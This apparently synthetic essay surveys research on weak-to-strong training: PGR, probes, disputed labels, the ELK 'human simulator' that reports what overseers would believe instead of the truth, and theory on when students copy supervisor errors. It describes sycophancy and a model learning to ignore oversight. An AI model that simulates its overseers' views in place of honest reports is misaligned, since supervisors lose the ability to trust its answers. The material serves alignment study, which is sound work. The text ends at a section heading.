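# Whether Training Strong Models on a Weak Supervisor's Disputed Labels Teaches Them Its Errors

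## What a disputed label is and what can be done with it

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model, the strong student, on answers from a less capable source, the weak supervisor. The supervisor may be a small model or a person judging work beyond their expertise. Each of the supervisor's answers used as a training target is a weak label, whether it is right or wrong.

Developers currently train language models partly by having people rate their responses, then making the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is about what happens when they no longer can, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code.

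Suppose a reviewer marks short programs as correct or buggy, and a developer will train a coding model on those marks. One program parses dates correctly but uses an idiom the reviewer has never seen, and the reviewer marks it as buggy. When the developer tests the model on this program before training, the model classifies it as correct. The program is then a disputed case, which is a training example whose weak label differs from the model's own view, meaning the answer the model would give without that label. Without an answer key, the developer cannot distinguish this case from one in which the reviewer has caught a real bug that the model missed.

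Training the model toward the reviewer's label may teach it to reproduce the reviewer's mistakes and say what reviewers want to hear. In the extreme, the model may become a "human simulator", which answers by predicting what its supervisor would say. If the developer instead accepts the model's own answer over the reviewer's, the model may learn that it can ignore oversight.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

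Nobody can count the student model's mistakes on tasks too hard for people to judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model instead of a human supervisor and chose tasks for which they already had the correct answers, called the ground truth. For the language benchmarks, they split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model on one half with the correct answers to create the weak supervisor. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The weak supervisor then answered the other half, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those answers. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with good labels, and they call that result the strong ceiling.

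A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may differ in kind from human errors. Their large models had also trained on plenty of human-level text about similar questions, which may make good answers easier to draw out than they would be on tasks beyond any human.

For questions with two possible answers, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives the training objective as the average, over all examples, of

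ℓ( ŷ · f(x) )

where ŷ is the weak label, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) is the student's score on question x, whose sign gives the student's answer. The penalty ℓ shrinks as the product grows. The true label appears nowhere in the expression. In a disputed case ŷ and f(x) have opposite signs, so the product is negative and the penalty is high. With the common logistic penalty, an example on which the student gives the label a 10% probability pulls on the student's score nine times as hard as one on which it gives the label 90%. So a confident dispute counts for far more in training, example for example, than a confident agreement, at least until the student's answer begins to move.

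### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if all its labels had been correct. In an image-recognition test by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student scored 64.2%, and the strong ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was about 0.42.

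PGR remains in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used it to score methods for training a four-billion-parameter model with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. In Anthropic's plain-language account of that work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for systems much more capable than humans.

PGR doesn't account for the student's accuracy before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a different measure, called recovery, which replaces the supervisor's accuracy in the PGR formula with the student's accuracy before training. In one of the paper's comparisons, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on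 correct ones. Recovery is 12%. The PGR formula gives about 83% for the same scores, but nearly all of that comes from the student's ability before training.

The alternative to a supervisor's disputed label is the student's own answer, so how well the student performed before training matters a great deal. A student can beat its supervisor and still end up worse than it began. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some strong students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

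### How to measure the model's own view

Researchers cannot directly observe what a model would have answered without a given label, so they estimate it in several ways, which can give different results.

The simplest way to find out what a strong model knows is to ask it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. Burns and colleagues found that both kinds of prompt produced poor answers from most model sizes and much better ones from the largest models, so a smaller model's wrong answer may reflect trouble with the prompt as much as ignorance of the subject. Few-shot prompts also need someone to label the worked examples. If the weak supervisor labels them, its errors affect the measurement. In the OpenAI tests, accuracy was lower with weak labels in the prompt than with correct ones.

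Asking the model the same question in several ways helps somewhat. In one method, Wen and colleagues give the untrained student each comparison in several wordings and in both orders. They take its average preference as its opinion and treat a wide spread as a sign that the opinion is unreliable. When they tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the preferences were too weak to use for correcting labels. They suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

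A second approach is to bypass the model's answer and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Probes sometimes find the right answer when the model's output is wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes trained to predict the true result of a sum were more than 90% accurate, and they often recovered that result when the model had printed a different one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a model answered each question repeatedly and a probe picked among the answers, which raised accuracy on every task tested.

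*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts and probes on the same questions and found that most disagreements came where the probe or the prompted answer was unsure. A disagreement therefore does not by itself show that the model "really" holds the probe's answer and that its output is a kind of lie. With GPT-J, an older open model, the probe was right on 88.6% of a set of science questions and the prompted answer on 84.1%. On a set of true and false factual claims, the probe was right on 71.0% and the prompted answer on 50.4%, little better than a coin toss. On the science questions, the prompted answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. They were numerous only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Part of the probe's advantage was better calibration, meaning that when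 it gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

The comparison is also uneven, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a probe learns from many labelled examples and a zero-shot prompt includes none. They used one prompt wording in each experiment and thought better wordings would probably change the results. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information it detects when answering.

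The need for labelled examples is the harder problem when training on disputed labels, because the developer lacks correct ones. Training a probe on labels from another task may not work. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73–0.91. In the same study, probes did far better than confidence measures taken from the model's output when questions were built around popular misconceptions, but no better on ordinary questions. Human labels may well be wrong where misconceptions are common, so this is some reason to use probes despite the difficulty of getting correct labels.

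Some probes need no labels, but such a probe can sort answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Wen and colleagues choose whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups agrees with the weak labels on most examples. This is sensible if the supervisor is usually right. If it were wrong more than half the time, a probe that had separated true answers from false ones perfectly would end up marking every true answer false and every false answer true.

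The last substitute is the student's current prediction, meaning its answer at a given point in training. Using it takes almost no extra compute, since training already produces it, and the confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction, relies on it. But after a few thousand weak labels, the prediction partly reflects the supervisor's labels, and an initial dispute may have disappeared because the student has learned the supervisor's answer. This change can also help. In tests by Burns and colleagues, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from its activations.

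Whether a case counts as disputed therefore depends on the measure. For the reviewer's date-parsing program, a prompt might give a faint "buggy" and a probe a fairly confident "correct". The reviewer's label of "buggy" would then count as disputed under the probe but not under the prompt.

### Four treatments

The developer can train toward the label, keeping "buggy" as the target and treating the example like any other. This is the ordinary practice and the baseline in most experiments. Its advantage is that nobody needs to measure the model's own view.

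Overriding replaces the label with the model's answer, so the target for the date-parsing program becomes "correct". The target can also be a weighted mixture of the label and the model's answer.

Exclusion removes the program from the training set, so neither answer becomes a target. Much existing work does something similar, but not identical. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the supervisor's internal activations to estimate how likely each weak label is to be correct, and training keeps only the labels with the highest estimates. The selection doesn't use the student's answer, so it can keep a disputed label and discard one on which both models agree. One method in Wen and colleagues is closer to exclusion. It compares each weak label with a probe of the student and gives the example very little weight where the two differ, on the reasoning that at least one of them must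 be wrong.

Flagging means reporting the dispute to people, who then decide what label to use, if any. In the example, the reviewer would learn that the model rates the program as correct, perhaps with its reasons, and would look again. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar scheme in which a human rater compares two responses, can request the model's critiques of both before choosing, and records how confident the choice is. Training can then use only the confident choices. In that scheme the rater decides when to request a critique, whereas under flagging the disagreement itself would prompt the second look. Ansh also distinguishes strengthening the supervision from getting good behaviour out of a student despite weak supervision. Flagging is meant to strengthen the supervision, and it can succeed only if people judge better when they see the model's objection.

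Overriding, excluding or flagging a disputed label requires some measure of the model's own view. With a bad measure, overriding would put wrong answers into the training data, excluding would throw away good examples, and flagging would waste the reviewer's time.

### A running example

In an invented example, a weak supervisor labels 1,000 yes/no cases and gets 800 right. The strong student's own view, however the developer measures it, is right on 900.

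| | Student's own view right | Student's own view wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervisor right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Supervisor wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The disputed cases are the 160 that only the student gets right and the 60 that only the supervisor gets right, 220 in all. On a yes/no question two wrong answers are necessarily the same answer, so on the remaining 40 errors the supervisor and the student agree. These are shared errors, and no dispute reveals them. (With open-ended questions both could be wrong in different ways, and some disputes would then have no right side.)

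The table relies on an answer key. A developer without one can separate the 780 agreements from the 220 disputes, but cannot identify the 40 agreements that are wrong or the 60 disputes in which the supervisor is right.

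## Why matching wrong labels could favour a model of the supervisor

In the running example, a student gets its best training score by reproducing all 1,000 weak labels, including the 200 wrong ones. It could do this by learning to predict what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain why training might favour this over answering honestly.

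An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond stolen and a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast what the camera will show in those cases, the predictor must represent the theft in some form. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal state, and train it on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

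This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports in human terms where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is still there.

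The argument that training favours the simulator has three premises:

1. Where the label is right, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, so they have the same loss.
2. Where the label is wrong, the simulator matches it and the translator pays for contradicting it.
3. Training moves the model toward whatever has the lower loss.

So any systematic error in the labels favours the simulator. The first premise assumes that the model knows the answer whenever the supervisor does, which overstates how well the translator would match the labels. In the running example, the supervisor is right and the student's own view is wrong in 60 cases, and training penalises an honest student on those too. On the 40 errors they share, training rewards the honest student for a wrong answer.

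Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on the case where every label is right. The two reporters then have equal loss, so the data doesn't favour either one. The same problem returns when a developer drops the disputed cases.

### The loss on the running example

The logistic penalty on a yes/no answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives the weak label. The penalty is 0.05 nats when p is 95% and 3.00 nats when p is 5%.

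The student's own view matches 780 labels and contradicts 220. If it states that view at 95% confidence every time, its average loss is

0.78 × 0.051 + 0.22 × 2.996 ≈ 0.70 nats per case.

| Student | Labels matched | Confidence | Loss per case (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States its own view | 780 | 95% | 0.70 |
| States its own view, best calibrated | 780 | 78% | 0.53 |
| Always right, best calibrated | 800 | 80% | 0.50 |
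| Perfect simulator | 1,000 | 95% | 0.05 |

The honest student's loss falls to 0.53 if it lowers its confidence to 78%, the share of labels that match its view. Knowing more hardly helps, since a student that was right on every case would still have a loss of 0.50. These figures assume that each student is equally confident on every case. An honest student could lower its loss further by being less confident where the supervisor tends to go wrong, but it would then have begun to model the supervisor.

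The simulator needn't be perfect either. One that predicted 90% of the labels, at 90% confidence, would pay 0.33.

This depends on the errors being predictable. If the reviewer had pressed the wrong key at random on a fifth of the programs, no student could predict which ones. On new programs, no student could then predict the reviewer's labels better than one that gave the correct answer a probability of 80%. Burns and colleagues built both extremes in a synthetic test. In one version, the weak model used a subset of the strong model's features, so the strong model could simulate its errors perfectly. In the other, the errors were random noise. They expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, so experiments with small-model supervisors may understate the problem.

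A different loss would also change the result. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only when a person finds it unambiguously worse. This loss would still penalise the honest student when a reviewer was confidently wrong, but not when the reviewer was merely unsure about an unfamiliar idiom.

### Four ways to learn a wrong answer

If a student calls the reviewer's date-parsing program "buggy" after training, it could have learned any of four things. To tell them apart, the developer could show the student a correct program from outside the training set that uses the idiom the reviewer didn't recognise.

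| What the student learned | Its answer on the new program | Its answer if told the reviewer now knows the idiom | Does it represent the program as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels, by memory | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| A rule that produces the errors | Buggy | Buggy | Not necessarily |
| A simulation of the supervisor | Buggy | Correct | Not necessarily |
| To comply knowingly | Buggy | Correct | Yes |

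Memorising wrong labels does little harm beyond the training set. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, points out that PGR does not measure memorisation. PGR is calculated from separate test cases, and a student that had only memorised a few wrong labels might score no worse on those cases.

A rule such as "programs with this idiom are buggy" applies to new programs but doesn't mention the reviewer, so information about the reviewer doesn't change the answer. A simulation depends on the reviewer and also produces kinds of errors that never occurred in training, such as passing a program whose bug the reviewer would not notice. Because simulation and knowing compliance both depend on the person judging, they are more likely to lead to sycophancy, which is agreement with a person's opinion at the expense of accuracy.

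In the table, a simulator and a knowing complier give the same two answers and differ only in whether the student has worked out that the program is correct. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes a related point about the vault (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). The human simulator it describes reasons much as a person would and isn't trying to look good to anyone. It doesn't consult the predictor, so it lacks the knowledge to answer harder questions. The essay argues that with perfect labels, "figure out the answer" is simpler to learn than "predict what people think", because predicting people takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. The more human biases show in the labels, the more likely the second becomes. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it makes wrong labels matter more, because a learner could use them to tell the supervisor's opinion from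 the truth.

### What the simulator costs to learn

The loss comparison leaves out how hard each solution is to learn. Developers can penalise complexity, and stopping training early may have a similar effect. This seems at first to favour the direct translator, because a simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor.

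But the predictor's model of the world can keep growing, while a person's stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and describe objects that move or flicker. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. A simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly, and it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

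Penalising computing time makes training more likely to produce the translator. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to reason from scratch using the human's picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues thought this was more promising than penalising complexity. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that human-style reasoning takes little computation, and they left open whether a carefully chosen dataset could prevent that.

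The simulator may also be very easy to add. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a model of people, and a reporter trained jointly with it can reuse that model. Language models seem close to this case, because predicting human text is a large part of their training. I would therefore not count on the difficulty of simulation to stop a language model from learning its human supervisor's errors.

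### How far finite training goes

Even if the simulator has the lowest loss, training may stop before reaching it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this for a very simple network, whose first layer is random and fixed so that only the output weights change. The supervisor learns from the truth, and its limited width is its only source of error. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

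The student picks up each component of the supervisor's function at a different speed. By time t it has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of a component, where ψ is the strength of that component in the student's network. At t = 5, the share is 99% for a component with ψ = 1 and 5% for one with ψ = 0.01. At t = 500 it is over 99% for both. When the true pattern lies in the strong components and much of the supervisor's error in the weak ones, a student that stops at the right time has learned the pattern and little of the error. With unlimited training it reproduces the supervisor exactly.

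The gain has a limit. If the target has size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1, the student's squared error cannot fall below 0.01. Some of these results rest on an approximation that the paper supports with simulations but does not prove. Unlike a language model, the student has no pre-training.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* has a similar result for single labels. In its simplified setting with plentiful data, there is very probably a point in training when the student fits every correctly labelled example and none of the wrongly labelled ones.

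In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the right time depends on the pattern the student should learn, and different parts of a pattern may require incompatible stopping times. A developer without correct answers cannot see when the true error starts to rise. EleutherAI used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. This guards against memorising, but these labels are a poor substitute for correct answers because a student also scores better on them when it gets better at predicting the supervisor's errors.

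### Whether the student's starting point favours the truth

EleutherAI describes the choice between learning the truth and learning the supervisor's habits in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is how plausible it finds each hypothesis before seeing any data, and then shifts toward the hypotheses that predict the data best. The supervisor's habits predict the weak labels better than the truth does, but a pre-trained student may start with a strong prior for the truth.

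In the running example, the simulator at 95% beats the calibrated honest student by 0.476 nats per case, which adds up to 476 nats, or about 686 bits, over 1,000 cases. An ideal Bayesian learner choosing between the two would settle on the simulator unless its prior favoured the honest student by more than 686 bits, or odds of more than 2^686 to 1. With 10,000 labels, the prior would have to exceed 6,860 bits. The prior doesn't grow with the number of labels, so if a good simulator is among the student's hypotheses, a prior for the truth only delays the point at which the learner chooses the simulator.

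Christiano and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by considering how many errors training could tolerate. If training already favoured the honest reporter, it would tolerate some errors, and if it needed only 10,000 examples to find that reporter, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They thought careful work could achieve very low error rates on questions that people can judge confidently, but the supervisor in the running example is wrong one time in five.

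This calculation assumes that the student has a good simulator of the supervisor available, which it may not have. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can correct its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. Suppose that, in the student's representation, correct programs with the unfamiliar idiom lie close to correct programs that the reviewer passed. A student that treats similar programs alike can't learn to reject the first group without also rejecting some of the second, where the reviewer's labels were right. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which restates the result, the student's true error can then be well below the supervisor's if this effect is strong and the student still agrees with most of the weak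 labels. Lang and colleagues also report evidence that the required conditions hold in practice.

Other theoretical work supports this. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple models that a student can outperform its supervisor when the constraints on its learning suit the true pattern better than the supervisor's do. They also show that a student can learn a task's easy features from the supervisor and rely on its own pre-training for the hard ones. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor, so a student that matched all the supervisor's answers would gain nothing.

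Greater capability could weaken this protection. If the student has a clear internal feature for the idiom, it can separate the two groups of programs and copy the reviewer's mistake without doing worse elsewhere. A more capable student probably has more such features.

### Demski's analysis of the limit

Demski (2025), in an essay also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that a strong enough student with a weak enough supervisor will learn the supervisor's errors if given enough weak labels. If the strong model is a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include the weak model, then with enough data it would learn to imitate the weak model.

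Demski uses coin flips to explain why this doesn't happen sooner. A weak model is undecided between "every flip is heads" and "every flip is tails", so a developer who samples flips from it one at a time gets a mixed sequence such as HTTHT. The strong model may contain both of the weak model's hypotheses but lack "each flip is fifty-fifty", the hypothesis that fits the sequence. A model therefore has to be much stronger than its supervisor before imitation is guaranteed. Demski compares this to video-game emulators, which need far more powerful hardware than the old consoles they reproduce.

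A student in this position is like someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences never learns the typos. But the reader could instead treat typos as random noise and reproduce them at about the same rate, a difficulty that Demski admits to being confused by. For yes/no labels, I think whether the student reproduces the noise depends on how the developer reads its output. A student that thinks each label has a 78% chance of matching its own view will contradict that view 22% of the time if the developer samples from those probabilities, but will always give its own view if the developer takes the more likely answer each time.

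The essay doesn't estimate how large the gap between student and supervisor must be, but it does suggest that imitation is more likely if the student's pre-training data already contains a lot of the supervisor's output. It also suggests that if the prior for truth comes from good human work in the pre-training data, it helps less on questions that no human has answered well.

Demski proposes treating each weak label as soft evidence. Instead of making a claim certain, a label might double its odds from 2:1 to 4:1, raising its probability from two-thirds to four-fifths. If every label doubled the odds, the student would still learn to imitate the supervisor, only more slowly, so Demski also caps the total influence of all the labels. In the running example, a cap of 100 bits would leave the honest answer ahead if the prior favoured it by 200 bits. The cap would also limit what the student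 learns from the 800 correct labels. Demski says the formal details are rushed and the idea offers no extra hope of superhuman performance.

A commenter objected that the weak model in the coin example predicts either all heads or all tails and would never produce a mixed sequence, so it seems unfair to expect the student to have a fifty-fifty hypothesis. Demski agreed that the example was badly chosen and explained that the flips stand for independent samples from a language model. The replacement example is a supervisor whose samples are 90% aligned with what people want and 10% misaligned. To imitate it, the student needs a hypothesis for the 90–10 mixture. Without one, it learns "aligned", the closest fit it has. Demski added that this account probably understates the role of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn.

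## When students learn a supervisor's errors and when they do not

Demski's argument concerns a student with as many labels as it needs, but real training runs use far fewer. Most of the evidence from practice goes back to an experiment OpenAI published in December 2023. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pre-trained but not yet made into assistants. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest, and the team tested many pairings of supervisor and student across that range.

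They turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes/no questions. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move, and the private comparisons that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well on it.

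In the baseline, called naive fine-tuning, the student trains on the weak labels as they are. Almost every student beat its supervisor, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR under naive fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
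| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

PGR doesn't show why a student falls short of the ceiling. It could be making mistakes of its own or repeating its supervisor's.

### Agreement and overfitting

To tell these apart, Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the fraction of test cases on which the student gives the supervisor's answer. Under naive fine-tuning, agreement was high for all three kinds of task and all model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be repeating some of its errors. In the running example, the supervisor is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. If a trained student agreed with it on 880 of 1,000 similar cases, at most 800 of those answers could be right, so the student would be repeating at least 80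 of the supervisor's 200 errors.

Of those 80 errors, 40 would be shared errors, because the student already gives those wrong answers before training. Only the other 40 would be imitation. The agreement measure counts both, so it overstates how many errors the student learned from the labels.

How accuracy changes during training is better evidence that students learn errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on correct test labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The students had apparently learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new cases. Memorising repeated examples, as in typical overfitting, can't explain the fall, because the students had seen each training example at most once. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

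Burns and colleagues estimated how much better each student would have done if training had stopped when its true accuracy peaked. Compared with training to the end, this added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, as EleutherAI did, recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. The gains from stopping at peak true accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements is often high partly by chance.

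The confidence loss reduced both copying and overfitting on the language tasks, but other common ways to restrain a model didn't help much. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which limit how far or how freely the weights can adapt, and saw no significant improvement. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training. These students were no more accurate, so a student may copy less simply because it has learned less.

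### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although larger models can fit more complicated patterns. This held even without early stopping. Researchers call this inverse scaling because the larger models did worse at matching the labels, which is what they were trained to do. The trend was strongest where the supervisor was wrong, and it also appeared in the probabilities that students gave to the supervisor's answers.

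Their explanation is that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pre-trained models, at least with limited data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, similarly found that models are surprisingly poor at matching each other even when they have the capacity to do so.

Shared errors could account for part of the trend. A larger model is more accurate, so it probably shares fewer of the supervisor's errors before training on its labels. Suppose a small student's answers already match 90 of the 200 wrong labels and a large student's match 40, and each learns 30 more in training. The small student ends with 120 of the supervisor's errors and the large one with 70, although both learned the same number. Comparing each student's agreement with the wrong labels before and after training would separate the errors it already shared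 from those it learned.

Inverse scaling is compatible with the finding that overfitting was worst when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. A large student can lose accuracy late in training and still finish with fewer of the supervisor's errors than a small student that made many of them from the start.

### Which errors students learn

Students learn some errors much more readily than others. Burns and colleagues tested this with the synthetic supervisors mentioned earlier, using science questions and linear classifiers built on the internal features of a mid-sized model. They first trained the supervisors that used only some of the student's features on 10,000 examples, then had them label another 13,000.

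Students trained on these labels hardly improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels they learned from. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy of the supervisor without the flips.

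They ran a broader test by fine-tuning whole models on the language datasets. For each dataset, they started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would have got wrong, choosing which ones by different rules:

- at random;
- the longest prompts;
- the shortest prompts;
- the cases on which the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- the cases that the strong ceiling model got right with most confidence.

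All the sets of labels had the same accuracy, but PGR varied widely among them. Tracking agreement during training on three of the datasets showed that students supervised by a real small model often generalised well at first and then began to learn its errors. Students overfitted much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

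If a reviewer stops reading long programs and marks them all as buggy, a student can easily learn this error because the student needs only a program's length to predict the label.

These results fit the account by Lang and colleagues, in which correctly labelled neighbours keep a student from learning a wrong label. When errors are random, nearly every wrongly labelled example has such neighbours. But with the reviewer who rejects long programs, if the model represents length clearly, a long program's neighbours are other long programs with the same wrong label, so they don't protect the student. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time can therefore produce very different students.

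### The link between gain and misfit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) turns this into an inequality for a simple kind of student. The task is to predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The student predicts it with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training finds the weights that bring its predictions closest to the supervisor's, measured by average squared difference. Whatever difference remains is called the misfit. Then

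student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats every possible predictor as a point, and the average squared difference between two predictors as the squared distance between their points.

1. The predictors that the student can reach form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set.
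2. Training takes the student to the point of the set closest to the supervisor.
3. The truth is assumed to be in the set as well. A small step from the student's point toward the truth stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor therefore meet at a right angle or wider.
4. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to such angles, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

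So the misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student could not reproduce. This depends on the assumption in step 3 that the student can represent the truth. In the paper's experiments, swapping the two models gave the supervisor the better features, and the misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened when both models had little pre-training data, because the larger one learned worse features than the smaller one. Disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only when the student has the better features for the task.

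In simulations and in tests on molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. The paper also uses the inequality to choose among students trained by different supervisors, taking the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. On one molecular dataset, this picked the best of eight students. However, all eight had true errors above this difference, and the chosen student's true error was 1.07 compared with a difference of 0.90. The paper's more general theorem adds terms for imperfect features and limited data, which evidently mattered in this test. The method also requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer needs some correct labels to estimate.

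The theorem doesn't cover classification, so it doesn't apply directly to yes/no labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a weaker result for classification. They measure error and disagreement by comparing probabilities, and assume that no model gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. The student's error can then differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The student could be better or worse than the supervisor within that limit, so disagreement makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. As training reduces the disagreement, it also reduces the largest possible gain. They also derive a similar limit for calibration, which implies that a student that closely matches a supervisor with misleading confidence will inherit that confidence.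 That would also make the student's current prediction a worse measure of its own view.

### What the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which supervisors a given student should learn from. They study a similar kind of student, with fixed features and squared error, but allow for a truth that its features cannot fully express. In the simplest case,

student's error = error with perfect labels + inherited error

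The student learns all of the supervisor's error that its own features can represent and none of the rest.

In one of their examples, the supervisors in two situations both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The same supervisor could lead to both results if its error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student's features can represent only the small part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If they can represent only the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the supervisor's.

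Li and Cai also simulated a group of supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by usefulness to the student. The rank correlation (1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed evenly in all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had a structure. With structured errors, choosing the most accurate supervisor would be a poor way to find the best one for training.

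A developer cannot work out the inherited error from any amount of unlabelled data. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors and students, and differ only in the correct answers. By their formulas, training on the first supervisor raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without correct labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Even a complete list of disputes would not help the developer decide, because every disagreement between student and supervisor is the same in both worlds. A sample of correct labels can show whether training helps.

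These results are exact but hold only for linear students and squared error. All the experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy is as poor a guide in practice.

### Conditions that keep errors out

Other theoretical work from 2026 looks for conditions under which a student learns the task without learning all of the supervisor's errors.

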